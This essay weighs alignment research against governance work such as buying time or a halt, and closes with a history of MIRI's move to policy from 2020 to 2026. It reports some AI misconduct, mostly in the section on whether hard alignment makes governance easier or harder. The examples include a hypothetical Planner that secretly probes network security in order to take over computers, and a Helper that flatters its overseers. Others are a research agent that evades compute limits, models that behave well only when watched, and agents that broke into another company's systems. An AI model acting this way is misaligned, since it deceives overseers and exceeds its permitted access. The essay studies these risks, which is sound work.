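Alignment might be hard because it involves steps that researchers can only do in order. Adding people doesn't shorten an experiment that has to run for a year. If harder problems contain more of these steps, then extra time is worth more than the same number of extra person-years, and pessimism does favour delay. Larsen and colleagues mention this possibility. But as the five-step example showed, a few extra days would hardly help with such a problem.

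In the extreme case where alignment is hopeless, neither an extra researcher nor an extra month would help solve it. A month's delay would still give everyone alive another month of life and campaigners another month to win a permanent ban, so any delay beats research. Difficulty also doesn't cancel out when research is compared with work on a permanent ban, because pessimism about alignment makes such a ban somewhat more valuable.

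The difficulty of alignment might also change how much delay a person can cause. A lab may be more willing to stop if its own tests show that a problem returns after each attempted fix. But those tests may also come too late or be too ambiguous to persuade anyone.

### Opposition, harm and skill

The most obvious objection to the rule is that it ignores the people building more capable AI. Linch, another commenter on Wasil's copy, guessed that there were about 300 alignment researchers and 30,000 people advancing AI's capabilities. Buying time would then be 100 times less efficient than research on average, so someone would have to be 100 times better at it than at research to justify choosing it. Emrik replied that the number of people advancing capabilities cancels out, because it lowers the chance of success whichever job a person takes.

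Both are partly right. The 30,000 people aren't a separate factor in the rule, but they affect how hard it is to cause three days of delay. In three days, they do about 250 person-years of work. To break even, someone who spends a five-year career buying time has to cancel 50 times her own labour, which she can't do by offsetting their work hour for hour. But a law or a manager's decision can stop thousands of people at once, so a small chance of influencing either may be enough. For example, 20 people who work for five years and together have a one in three chance of delaying dangerous AI by six months roughly break even.

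Linch's second reply, which is harder to answer, is that even developers who would welcome a cheap alignment method have strong reasons to resist being slowed down. That resistance is likely to grow as more people's careers and money depend on AI. Emrik answered that more AI researchers also means more people a good argument could reach. This is true, but the two effects needn't be the same size, and persuading an engineer is of limited use if she can't stop the project.

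More people working on governance could also do harm. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, was considering governance work himself but thought the world would get worse if more people followed Larsen and colleagues' advice. He argued that telling people AI will be immensely powerful can make them want to build it first, and that a community that spends its time on advocacy tends to lose its ability to think clearly. He also expected the rules to be badly designed, and thought regulation had failed to make nuclear power safer. Max Clarke pointed out on the other forum that failed outreach can make later cooperation with AI researchers harder, whereas someone who fails at alignment research has mostly wasted their own time.

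If there is a 40% chance that a person's efforts bring dangerous AI closer by as much as success would have delayed it, the expected delay falls by four fifths. She would then need to be able to cause about 15 days of delay instead of three. At 50%, the expected delay would be zero, however large an effect she could have. That figure may be realistic. A commenter on *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range* cites Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI governance funding, as saying that almost all the governance projects he looked into were as likely to do harm as good.

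Technical research carries this risk too. Another commenter, RobertM, noted that much progress in AI capabilities came from work begun for the sake of alignment, and gave OpenAI as an example. Clarke found it surprisingly hard to think of ideas that would help alignment without also helping capabilities. Still, a week of careless lobbying seems able to do more damage than a week of careless theory. This is a reason to choose advocates carefully, and not to send half a field into politics because the average effect looks positive.

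The choice also depends on a person's skills. Larsen and colleagues thought that buying time required communication, experimental design and the ability to build on other people's ideas, while alignment research required abstract thinking and a tolerance for long confusion. One reader objected that the first list described empirical machine-learning researchers well, and that the field can hardly spare them. Emrik suspected that a few people also have most of the effect in buying time, since influence tends to go to those who already have it. If so, a median researcher who switches to advocacy may achieve very little.

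Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, argued more bluntly that anyone the post persuaded to switch was probably a poor fit for ambitious work of this kind, because they had only just noticed that strategy and governance might matter. He wanted people who understood both the technical and the strategic problems, and feared an influx of people who understood neither. Mau was more encouraging, and suggested that newcomers spend at least ten hours reading and another ten talking to people in the field, on topics such as chip supply chains, antitrust law and US-China relations.

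Comparative advantage determines who should switch, so someone who is worse at both research and advocacy can still be the right person to move. For example, an average researcher might be able to cause two days of delay over five years by switching, while a weaker one who does a tenth as much research could cause only one. If there are 600 researchers, the average one should stay because it would take three days of delay to make up for their lost research, but the weaker one should switch because they would need only about seven hours. The same calculation explains why a brilliant researcher who would make a good advocate may have the least reason to switch.

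### When AI systems do the research

The arithmetic so far assumes that people do the alignment research, but AI agents increasingly do some of it. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tried them on a small model and compared results. A separate evaluator scored the models and kept one test hidden from the agents.

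Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. On all seven failures for which people offered ideas, the agents' best method beat the best human one, after about six hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the hardware that trained the models, and the researchers were paid $150. The comparison favours the agents, since the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Those advantages don't explain a second result as easily. The agents did no better in 30 runs that started from a human idea than in 30 runs where they chose their own direction.

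The agents have begun to work on large models too. In about 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 brought an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 to 65% on an alignment audit. The released version, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

This lowers the value of a person who would spend next year fixing failures that existing tests can measure, but not of someone who works out what to test. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) studied agents that create benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI systems, and found that people still played a pivotal role, particularly in coming up with ideas. The two results are compatible because people chose the failures and benchmarks in Chen and colleagues' experiment before the agents started.

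OpenAI's records of its own research show a similar division of labour. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that the company's agents did more of the implementation and experiments between January and August 2026, but still rarely did high-level planning. The Rundown AI reports that a person had to step in on more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

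Checking AI agents' alignment research may become the scarcest kind of work. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues, describes a programme in which each generation of AI agents helps to align the next, and people hand over more of the research each time. At every step, the programme has to produce an estimate of the chance that the next system isn't scheming (secretly working against its developers). According to the UK AI Security Institute's abstract of the work, this estimate could be convincing and catastrophically wrong even if the agents are honest. Many of the tasks have no clear standard of success, and human judges make systematic mistakes on them, so errors go unnoticed and accumulate. A person who could catch those errors might contribute more in 2027 than any alignment researcher did in 2022.

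Automation also changes when a delay is worth having. In 2022 Larsen and colleagues guessed that a year of alignment research with AI assistants might be worth 5 to 10 years without them. If the upper figure is right and the assistants arrive for the last of the five years, a researcher who switches to buying time now gives up the equivalent of 14 ordinary years of research, four at the old pace and ten in the final year. To make up for that, she would have to cause a delay of eight and a half days today, or of 20 hours in the final year, when 600 people are each working ten times as fast. Automated research has therefore weakened the case for an immediate pause and strengthened the case for a later one, at least for people who want the pause so that alignment research can catch up.

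The difference would be much smaller if agents could speed up only part of the work. If they did half of it ten times as fast and the other half no faster, research as a whole would go less than twice as fast. She would then need about two days of delay in the final year, compared with three and a half today.

A pause in the final year requires preparation. People would have to agree in advance which test results should make a lab stop, and the lab would have to be willing to stop when it saw them. Much of the work of gaining time later therefore has to happen now, and it would remain necessary even if AI agents became excellent researchers. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Joe Carlsmith lists too little time, money and staff among the ways automated alignment could fail, and concludes that restraint in building more capable AI remains extremely important.

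Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs* gives a reason to save time for the point when people first hand over the work to AI systems. Redwood hopes that those systems will themselves make later handovers safer. If that is right, mistakes in the first handover do the most harm, and the weeks before it are the most valuable to gain. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* recommends that a company with a limited lead over its rivals accept some extra risk of losing control at earlier stages to have more time for this one. A company that uses up its lead on an earlier pause may have to rush the handover.

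## Models: whether hard alignment makes governance easier or harder

The formulas so far used the same chance of a halt however hard alignment turns out to be. But a halt prevents a catastrophe from misaligned AI only if alignment would otherwise have failed, so someone deciding whether to campaign for a halt needs to know how likely one is if alignment is hard. That chance could be much higher or lower than the average across all levels of difficulty.

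### The chance of a halt if alignment is hard

Suppose there is an 80% chance that alignment is too hard to solve in time, and a 10% chance of a lasting halt. People in these debates call possible futures "worlds", so 80% of worlds are hard. If a halt is equally likely in hard and easy worlds, it rescues 8% of all worlds. But the same 10% average is compatible with quite different situations:

| Chance of a halt in hard worlds | Chance of a halt in easy worlds | Average chance | Worlds that a halt rescues | Share of halts that happen in hard worlds |
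|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 10% | 8% | 80% |
| 5% | 30% | 10% | 4% | 40% |
| 12% | 2% | 10% | 9.6% | 96% |

In the second row, 60% of halts happen where researchers would have solved alignment anyway. In those worlds, people give up some of the benefits of AI without gaining any protection from misalignment. If the average chance of a halt is 10%, halts could rescue anywhere from no worlds, if they happen only in easy ones, to 10% of worlds, if they happen only in hard ones.

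*AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, uses the analogy of a castaway who could be picked up by either of two boat companies. To work out her chances, she needs to know how likely the second company is to send a boat if the first doesn't. The second company's overall record could mislead her, since a storm might keep both boats in port. The paper applies this to four ways of surviving AI: a scientific barrier to very powerful systems, a ban, alignment, and oversight good enough to catch and disable dangerous systems. If each has a 50% chance of working when the earlier ones have failed, the chance of destruction is 6.25%. If each has a 50% chance overall but all four always fail together, it is 50%.

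Alignment difficulty has more than two levels. Carlsmith (2025), in *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, separates the "problem profile" from the "competence profile". The problem profile consists of technical facts that nobody can change, such as which kinds of training produce scheming models. The competence profile is the range of such problems that a civilisation would survive. To get the overall chance of survival, you multiply the chance of each problem profile by the chance of surviving it, then add the results.

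The same goes for extra effort. A campaign that raises the average chance of a halt by one percentage point might add 1.25 points in hard worlds and nothing in easy ones, or five points in easy worlds and nothing in hard ones, in which case it would save nobody. Which is closer to the truth depends on how the difficulty of alignment affects political will, and it can do so in several ways.

### Visible failures, hidden failures and accidents

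When alignment is fairly easy, AI systems tend to fail visibly. *How difficult is AI Alignment?* gives the example of a system for automating research that tried to get round limits on its computing use and download unauthorised software. People noticed, and the system wasn't exploiting gaps in its oversight. Failures like this can alarm the public, but they come from the easy end of the difficulty scale, where careful use of ordinary feedback is enough to fix them.

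Further up the scale, the article describes a hypothetical assistant called Helper that tells the truth whenever someone could check. But when asked about a new economic policy that no human expert can analyse, it gives the answer its overseer would prefer. In a still harder case, Planner writes excellent factory schedules while secretly studying the factory's network security. It passes up small gains and waits until it is certain it can take over more computers. Until then, a politician visiting the factory would see only a very good scheduling system.

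Suppose, with invented numbers, that governments impose a halt in 30% of worlds where safety tests go badly and 3% of worlds where they go well. Tests go badly in 10% of worlds where alignment is easy, because models misbehave openly, but in only 1% of worlds where it is hard, because models behave well whenever anyone is watching. The chance of a halt is then 5.7% in easy worlds and 3.3% in hard ones. If better tests exposed the problem in 30% of hard worlds, the chance of a halt in those worlds would rise to 11.1%.

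But some hard problems are visible. At level 7 of the ten-level scale, researchers can still run contained experiments, and might show officials a dangerous failure that returns after every fix. That would probably be more alarming than anything officials would see if alignment were easy. At level 8, researchers can no longer run such experiments. The chance of a halt might therefore rise with difficulty up to a point and then fall.

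An accident could also cause alarm. Cappelen and colleagues think one is more likely to lead to a ban if it is large, if an AI system clearly caused it, and if developers couldn't easily have avoided it by adjusting the system. The last condition is more likely to be met if alignment is hard. Similar accidents may then keep happening, whereas a company that could easily align its system could apologise and release a fixed version. The large accidents most likely to persuade governments are also the least likely to happen, and a large enough one would leave no one able to pass a ban.

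### When progress lowers alarm

Good results from alignment research reassure people whether or not the underlying problem has been solved. *How difficult is AI Alignment?* describes an imaginary company that spends years removing deceptive behaviour from systems up to human level, then applies the same methods to a more powerful system and deploys it. That system has a hidden goal and has become better at resisting the training. Until the deployment, the company's record would look the same as that of a company that had solved alignment.

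Good test results may not be evidence of safety. In the invented example, models pass the tests in 90% of easy worlds and 99% of hard ones, so someone who was 80% sure that alignment is hard should be about 81% sure after a pass. Few officials are likely to interpret a pass that way. If the improved tests failed models in 30% of hard worlds, a pass would lower the figure only to about 76%.

Even real progress in AI safety can make a ban on AI development less likely. In what Cappelen and colleagues call the Crucial Scenario, an AI system in 2030 could destroy a small city, but a safety technology stops it. Because the city survives, nobody stops AI development. Ten years later, a more powerful system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. If the technology hadn't existed, the loss of the city might have led to a ban.

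They conclude that safety researchers who take a ban seriously should put some effort into "accident leveraging", which means making it more likely that an accident leads to a ban. This may also be a reason to prefer rules that make companies pay for accidents over licensing rules that prevent more of them. They don't say people should let accidents happen. Preventing an accident spares its victims, and it may barely change the chance of a ban.

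They also suggest that a near-accident might be enough. If so, developers could stop a disaster and publish how close it came, giving campaigners some of the same evidence without any deaths. Companies would often prefer to keep a near-accident quiet, so a law requiring disclosure could be unusually useful in worlds where alignment is hard.

### Agreement about the danger

Experts currently disagree about how hard alignment is, which makes it difficult for officials to defend a policy as expensive as a halt lasting decades. If experts came to agree that nobody could solve alignment within fifty years, such a halt would be much easier to defend, and rules that delayed dangerous AI by only a few months would look inadequate.

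Agreement could also change how rival governments treat each other. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, considers two countries that could each rush to build superintelligence. In his example, one country puts the risk of extinction at 50% if it builds the system first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. Suppose the country values a future that it leads at 100, one that its rival leads at 40, a shared one at 70, and extinction at 0. If both rush, each is equally likely to finish first. The last column of the table divides all the risks by ten.

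| What happens | Value to the country if alignment is hard | Value if the risks are a tenth as large |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 63 | 69 |
| It rushes and its rival holds back | 50 | 95 |
| Both rush | 33 | 66 |
| It holds back and its rival rushes | 16 | 38 |

With the smaller risks, the country does better by rushing no matter what its rival does, although both would be slightly better off if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so an agreement would need strong enforcement. With the larger risks, the country should rush if its rival rushes but hold back if its rival holds back. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate. Each side still has to trust the other, but neither gains by breaking an agreement the other is keeping.

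On this path, hard alignment makes governance easier if both governments believe it is hard. Carlsmith notes that a government that doubts the danger may rush whatever anyone else does. Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, questions the common view that coordination is difficult, and points out that four of the people apparently caught up in the race say AI poses a huge and imminent risk. They might reach a deal more easily than sceptics would, but they are still racing despite accepting the danger, so shared belief may not be enough.

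### When progress is fast

Rapid AI progress leaves less time for both alignment research and politics. If a treaty takes two years to negotiate and dangerous AI arrives a year after the first convincing evidence, the treaty comes too late. Rapid progress would also make a halt harder to maintain. Carlsmith calculates that if a leading developer paused while algorithms kept improving at the rate of recent years, a rival with a tenth of its computing power could catch up in a little over two years. If algorithms improved twice as fast, the rival would need only about 13 months.

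Fast progress can also increase political will, because it makes AI's capabilities harder to deny. Carlsmith thinks attitudes might change dramatically as AI begins to transform the world, and the lab leaders' call for slower progress in September 2026 came amid rapid advances and several AI incidents. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether the alarming developments come years or weeks before the dangerous ones.

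### Would a competent civilisation succeed at both?

The same competence helps with both alignment and a halt, which raises a more general objection to relying on governance. A civilisation that couldn't manage alignment research might well mishandle a treaty too, so halts would tend to happen in worlds that didn't need them.

Carlsmith calls this general competence "backdrop capacity". It includes the quality of a society's institutions, public debate and forecasting, and its ability to settle conflicts. He thinks it affects progress on safety, the ability to judge risks, and the ability to hold back AI development when necessary.

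How much this matters depends on how strongly competence affects the outcome. Suppose there is a 20% chance that our civilisation is competent. If it is, alignment and a halt each have a 45% chance of success, independently of each other. If it isn't, each has a 1.25% chance, so each has a 10% chance overall. If alignment fails, the chance that our civilisation is competent drops to 12%, and the chance of a halt drops to 6.6%, which is a substantial reduction but doesn't make governance hopeless. If the chances of success are instead 18% with competence and 2% without it, and our civilisation is equally likely to be competent or not, the chance of a halt drops only from 10% to 9.3%.

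The reason for someone's pessimism therefore matters as well as the amount. Suppose two people both give alignment a 5% chance of success. One thinks that deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems, can't reliably produce the goals its developers intend. If she is right, the failure of alignment is very little evidence about governments' competence, so she has no need to lower her estimate of it. The other thinks the technical problem is manageable but that companies will cut corners and officials will let them. Those weaknesses would also hinder a halt, so he should be less hopeful about governance than she is.

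Research and diplomacy also require different strengths. A few hundred talented people might solve alignment in a badly governed world, but they couldn't make that world halt AI development. Governments could agree to stop building a technology they don't understand. Success in alignment is probably correlated with success in governance, but far from perfectly.

### Problems that decision-makers can and can't see

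So far, "hidden" has meant that a model conceals its misbehaviour, but a problem can also go unnoticed because it is obscure or because the people in charge have a blind spot. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (November 2025), Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography, distinguishes "legible" problems, which company leaders and policymakers can see and understand, from "illegible" ones, which they can't. He argues that leaders are unlikely to deploy a system while a legible problem remains unsolved, but may well deploy one with an illegible problem.

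If a company will release a system as soon as it has solved the last visible problem, and a team solves that problem a year early, everyone working on the invisible problems has a year less to solve them. Wei Dai therefore thinks that work on highly visible problems has little value for preventing extinction and may do harm. Work on an invisible problem doesn't have this drawback at first, but can develop it if the problem becomes widely understood while others remain hidden. Researchers should be ready to change direction when that happens.

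On this view, advocates' most important job is to make invisible problems visible, which Wei Dai considers almost as good as solving them. He also criticises MIRI for concentrating only on takeover by misaligned AI, because if someone announced a breakthrough in alignment, the public would see no further reason to hold back AI development, even though other serious problems remained.

His examples, in *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, include the likely advantage of attackers over defenders and the concentration of power that could follow if AI systems become very good at coordinating. Another is that AI systems may need to be good at philosophy before people can safely rely on them for safety research. He discussed a similar worry in Forethought's interview *Could AI help solve philosophy?*, which covers whether the wisdom of AI systems will lag behind their skill at coding and mathematics.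 He found it hard not to feel somewhat hopeless about getting all these problems across to the right people.

Several readers doubted that visible problems stop anyone. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself MechaHitler. Another reply restated Wei Dai's argument to cover only problems that would delay a release. The restated argument is sound but applies to far fewer problems. If few visible problems delay a release, solving a visible problem does little harm, but making another one visible also does little good.

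Wei Dai summarises a counterargument from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, that people may have to learn to align current models before they can tackle the harder and less visible problem of aligning stronger ones. A reader also noted that many problems familiar to safety researchers may still be invisible to executives and policymakers. A researcher who demonstrates deception in a current model may therefore be doing what Wei Dai recommends, even though her colleagues have known about the problem for years.

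### Choosing the kind of governance

Another view is that the difficulty of alignment should mainly determine which policies people pursue, and has less to do with how many people work on policy. *Different senses of alignment by default* distinguishes five positions:

| View of alignment | What governance should do about misalignment |
|---|---|
| Advanced AI will be aligned whatever people do | Almost nothing; misuse and economic disruption matter more |
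| Market incentives are enough | Light transparency rules, if any |
| Markets, social norms and ordinary policy are enough | Moderate rules, such as protection for whistleblowers |
| Solvable with special effort | Regulate frontier developers, reform liability, fund research |
| Too hard without radical limits on AI | International treaties and limits on computing power to slow or stop development |

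The post's author compares policies by multiplying the chance of each kind of world by a policy's value there and by its tractability. The author gives the fourth position a little under a 50% chance and the fifth much less, but concentrates on the fourth because policies suited to the fifth would be immensely hard to coordinate and enforce, and might do harm if alignment is solvable.

Suppose someone puts 45% on the fourth position and 15% on the fifth. For a year spent working for a halt to match the expected value of a year spent on ordinary regulation, it would have to achieve three times as much if the fifth position is true as the regulation work would if the fourth is true. If the probabilities were instead 15% and 80%, the halt work would have to achieve only about a fifth as much. As in the earlier comparison of a ban with safety rules, pessimism affects this choice more than the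 choice between governance and research, because researchers can also adapt their work to worlds where alignment is harder.

Martin, Bullock and Katzke (2024) reach a similar result in *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies*. They favour cooperative development if alignment is fairly easy and there is plenty of time. Seeking a strategic advantage over rivals becomes more attractive if alignment is moderately hard or time is short, though they think this strategy itself creates the most risk. A global moratorium may be necessary if alignment is very hard or time is extremely short, but they consider it the least viable of the three. As the opening example showed, it matters whether a moratorium would be just as unlikely in the situations where one is needed.

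People who agree on how hard alignment is can still disagree about almost everything else. Some think views on alignment account for about 90% of the variation in people's strategies. Others think most disagreement is about politics, including what rival groups would agree to, how conflicts between them would unfold, and whether a company that says it cares about safety would act on it.

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, finds it "disturbingly plausible" that alignment is extremely hard, and objects to plans under which we die if it is. But he opposes shifting almost entirely from technical work to restraining AI. He thinks an international pause of a few years may be enforceable but doubts that one could last for decades, and he worries that it would concentrate power or help authoritarian states. A commenter on Wei Dai's post would stop AI development first and then work patiently on the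 remaining problems, arguing that stopping changes the world least and so carries the fewest unknown risks.

In the opening example, two people are both 80% sure that alignment is hard. One puts the chance of a halt in hard worlds at 12% and the other at 5%, so the first expects halts to rescue 2.4 times as many worlds. If either became 95% sure that alignment is hard, the number of worlds they expect halts to rescue would rise by less than a fifth.

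## Case history: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2020 to 2026

MIRI's move from alignment research to policy is a good test of the inference because it happened in two steps. MIRI began cutting back its research in late 2020 and took up policy only in 2023. In between, its leaders were more pessimistic about alignment than almost anyone else in the field, but they still didn't expect governments to help.

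### A research programme ends

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded MIRI in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because they assumed greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and MIRI turned to alignment around 2003. From 2013 it worked mainly on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how an idealised agent would reason and pursue goals. In 2017 it moved most of its effort to new alignment projects that involved much more engineering.

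In December 2020 Nate Soares, now MIRI's president, wrote that the engineering push had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. Over the next two years, according to MIRI's January 2024 strategy update, the institute looked for better plans, supported its existing research on a smaller scale, debated with other researchers and wrote up its reasons for thinking the situation was dire. The agent foundations team stayed the same size and did not try to grow. MIRI's spending fell 30%, from $7.7 million in 2020 to $5.4 million in 2022.

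In 2021, pessimism about alignment was not enough to make MIRI move to governance. Late that year, Yudkowsky called the situation "incredibly grim" and wrote that he saw no way out through hard work alone. MIRI thought researchers understood far too little about aligning systems smarter than people, and that most of the field was working on topics that missed the main difficulties. But it still had much more hope in a technical solution than in an international halt, because it considered the obstacles to a halt so obvious. Yudkowsky argued that year that humanity had a technical problem at any remotely plausible level of international coordination.

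At first, MIRI's pessimism led it to do less research, but not more policy work. Some of the money it didn't spend stayed in reserve. MIRI ran no formal fundraiser between 2019 and late 2025, so those savings probably helped pay for the policy work that followed.

### "Death with Dignity" and the case for something else

On 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky published "Death with Dignity", a post announcing a new strategy for MIRI. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) describes the post as ostensibly an April Fool's joke. Yudkowsky wrote that humanity "isn't going to solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard", and that survival was unattainable. He proposed counting improvements in the log-odds of survival, which gave people a reason to keep working anyway.

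*The case for Doing Something Else (if Alignment is doomed)* raised the objection within days. It described a hypothetical safety researcher who is more than 99% sure that the approach he knows best will fail, yet recommends that everyone keep working on it and ignore the alternatives. It didn't attribute this position to Yudkowsky, but said it wasn't obvious how his differed. The piece granted that MIRI might be right to stay with alignment because that was its comparative advantage, but said MIRI could then have explained this and told everyone else to try something different.

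One commenter replied that MIRI had looked for alternatives, but they seemed doomed too. As this commenter understood it, MIRI had considered a ban on AI research and judged it practically impossible, because governments couldn't even ban gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous. If that was MIRI's reasoning, it was consistent, since being pessimistic about one route doesn't justify switching to another that looks worse.

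The objection is stronger on evidence. The author asked how anyone could be so sure that political approaches would fail when so few people had tried them. MIRI's doubts about alignment came from years of working on it, but its doubts about politics rested mostly on argument, little of which, the author complained, had been published. A commenter suggested that Yudkowsky might be leaving out the details on purpose, because anyone able to solve a large part of the problem should be able to see the flaws unaided. Withholding the details may be a sensible way to train researchers, but it doesn't help a field decide what its people should work on.

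When two approaches look almost hopeless, a test of the less familiar one that takes little effort can be more useful than another year of work on the familiar one. MIRI got such a test the following spring.

### What changed in 2023

OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 impressed some of MIRI's staff more than they had expected. The models suggested that developers might need few or no further advances in algorithms to build AI that could destroy the world. In a poll that autumn, most of MIRI's researchers estimated when human-level general AI would arrive. The median estimate was nine years away, and one outlier said 52.

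The public reaction was more encouraging. In February 2023 Yudkowsky gave an interview on the Bankless podcast, and in March he wrote an article for TIME calling for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large new training runs, enforced by an international agreement. The article was TIME's most visited page for a week, and the response to it and the interview pleasantly surprised MIRI. Later that year, the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed it, along with hundreds of scientists and public figures.

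Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, attended a US Senate forum on AI that year. Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, opened it by asking participants how likely they thought a doomsday scenario was. Bourgon wrote in his statement that humanity was "nowhere near" solving alignment, but that MIRI hoped a large research effort, plausibly lasting several generations, would eventually succeed. This timescale helps explain why MIRI wants a very long halt rather than a pause of a year or two.

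MIRI gave two reasons for its new strategy in January 2024. One was that "our hope in anyone finding technical solutions in time has declined". The other was that the "moderate success" of its communications had made it more hopeful about governments. It admitted that policy efforts seemed "very unlikely to save us", but thought every other plan it knew of was even less likely to succeed.

Losing hope in alignment can be a good reason to do less research, but as the earlier formulas showed, it barely raises the value of a halt for someone who already expected alignment to fail. MIRI therefore needed its second reason, that advocacy could achieve more than it had thought, to explain why policy became worth doing.

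MIRI shifted to governance because its view of politics changed, but the shift still depended on pessimism about alignment. When commenters challenged the new strategy in the discussion of MIRI's update, a member of its staff replied that he would be "much less gung-ho" about government intervention without the premise that nobody would solve alignment in time.

Yudkowsky's account gives more weight to despair. He later wrote that he had been arguing against people who expected policy to remove the danger, that he was still no great optimist about policy, and that nothing else was left. But despair alone doesn't explain the timing. Someone moved only by despair might turn to governance as soon as the last technical idea failed, without new evidence about politics. MIRI had run out of promising technical ideas more than two years before his TIME article, and by the time he wrote it he had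 some such evidence. He mentions in the article that many non-specialists had been surprisingly reasonable on first hearing about the danger.

MIRI's claim that all other plans are less likely to succeed also compares the plans' chances of success, not how much extra effort would improve those chances. The public response was better evidence about the effect of extra effort. One interview and one article had reached a very large audience, which showed that a small organisation like MIRI could get attention with few resources, but not that attention would make a halt more likely.

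MIRI thinks that ChatGPT, released in November 2022, helped to change what people were willing to discuss. If MIRI had run this test in 2021, the same article might have been ignored, and MIRI would have taken that as proof that politics was hopeless.

Other people changed their minds around the same time. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, recalls that until about 2023 people working on AI safety generally thought a global pause was very unlikely, and that they raised their estimate as the public realised what ChatGPT implied. *Today might be my last birthday* recalls paying little attention to governments, thinking they couldn't be sane enough to intervene, and cites the statement on extinction risk as one of the things that made it easier to get people to listen. Both accounts emphasise new hope in politics, which makes it less likely that MIRI invented its second reason to justify a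 decision it had already made.

### Dissent

Lisa Thiergart, a MIRI staff member, disagreed with the overall choice in a footnote to the 2024 update. She accepted that MIRI could contribute to a push for regulation in the short term, but thought its comparative advantage in the medium to long term lay more in research. She wanted MIRI to hire more people for experimental work.

She still wanted MIRI to change its work. She favored research that would help regulators, such as on which measurements a safety standard should use, and technical arguments aimed at government science advisers and decision-makers in AI companies. MIRI planned to make more philosophical arguments to the general public, which she thought the field needed less. She also expected to achieve more by influencing the companies than by hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years.

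She disagreed mostly about what MIRI's people did well, and someone can share that view however pessimistic they are about alignment. MIRI partly took the course she proposed by building a technical governance team that studies, among other things, how countries could check that others were complying with a halt. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of MIRI's update welcomed the change but said that MIRI had probably recruited many of its staff for their technical knowledge and their optimism about solving alignment, and that campaigning may need quite different skills.

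MIRI dealt with this largely by hiring, and spent much of 2024 recruiting and training people for new communications and governance teams. An individual alignment researcher who moved to governance would have to do the work herself, whether or not she was suited to politics. MIRI's example is therefore weaker evidence for her than it looks, even if she shares all of its beliefs.

Another objection was that MIRI's message could backfire. A commenter whom one reply addresses as Wei Dai, who later wrote about legible and illegible safety problems, worried about MIRI staking its communications on alignment being hard. If alignment then appeared to make progress, MIRI could lose so much credibility that nobody would listen to its other warnings. Even illusory progress could do this, because most people couldn't tell it from real progress. He also feared that MIRI's mistakes could discredit everyone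 else who wanted a pause.

The MIRI staff member who replied thought that MIRI should say what it believed and that people should trust it less if it turned out to be wrong. He also said that MIRI wasn't relying on this one claim. Policymakers could check for themselves that alignment was unsolved and that experts disagreed about how to solve it. They would find it much harder to judge whether a solution was generations away, so MIRI didn't need to convince them of that.

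Some of the apparent progress has now arrived, as the opening section described, but MIRI reaches far more people than it did in 2024, so the feared collapse in its credibility hasn't happened. MIRI may have been lucky, because in the summer of 2026 AI agents from OpenAI broke into another company's systems, which made good results on safety tests less reassuring.

The same commenter thought there was about a 50% chance of disaster from failed alignment, and about the same chance of losing most of the future's value even if alignment succeeded. He thought these risks were more than enough to justify something like a pause. After a good deal of technical progress, a case for governance based on these estimates would still hold, but MIRI's would be much weaker.

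A different commenter questioned the pessimism itself. They estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever developed original approaches to alignment, and that many of them shared similar assumptions. Physicists in the late nineteenth century spent decades looking for the ether, the medium they thought light travelled through, before Einstein showed that they didn't need it. Alignment could look just as hopeless until somebody found the right concepts, perhaps within ten years. The analogy also gives reason for doubt, since most fields that look stuck don't get a breakthrough like Einstein's within a predicted time. But the estimate is a good reason to be cautious about MIRI's evidence, because the failure of its own programme showed more about that programme than about approaches nobody had tried.

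### From research institute to campaign

MIRI published a communications strategy in May 2024, and by the end of the year it described its new focus as informing policymakers and the public about the danger and trying to mobilise a response. It now thought an extinction-level catastrophe was extremely likely unless governments jointly suspended frontier AI research. If governments weren't ready to do that, MIRI wanted them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop a dangerous project or the whole field later. Building an off switch is a more modest goal than a halt, and people who think alignment is only moderately hard can support it too.

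The change put MIRI's income at risk. MIRI had $16 million in reserve at the end of 2024, enough for just over two years, but didn't know whether the people who had paid for its alignment research would also pay for campaigning. Expected spending rose from $5.6 million in 2024 to about $7.1 million in 2025. By December 2025, MIRI had funds for only 15 months and was trying to raise enough for 24. That month it described itself as having two teams, communications and governance, although it still supported a small amount of alignment research. About seven people worked full time on communications, including Yudkowsky and Soares.

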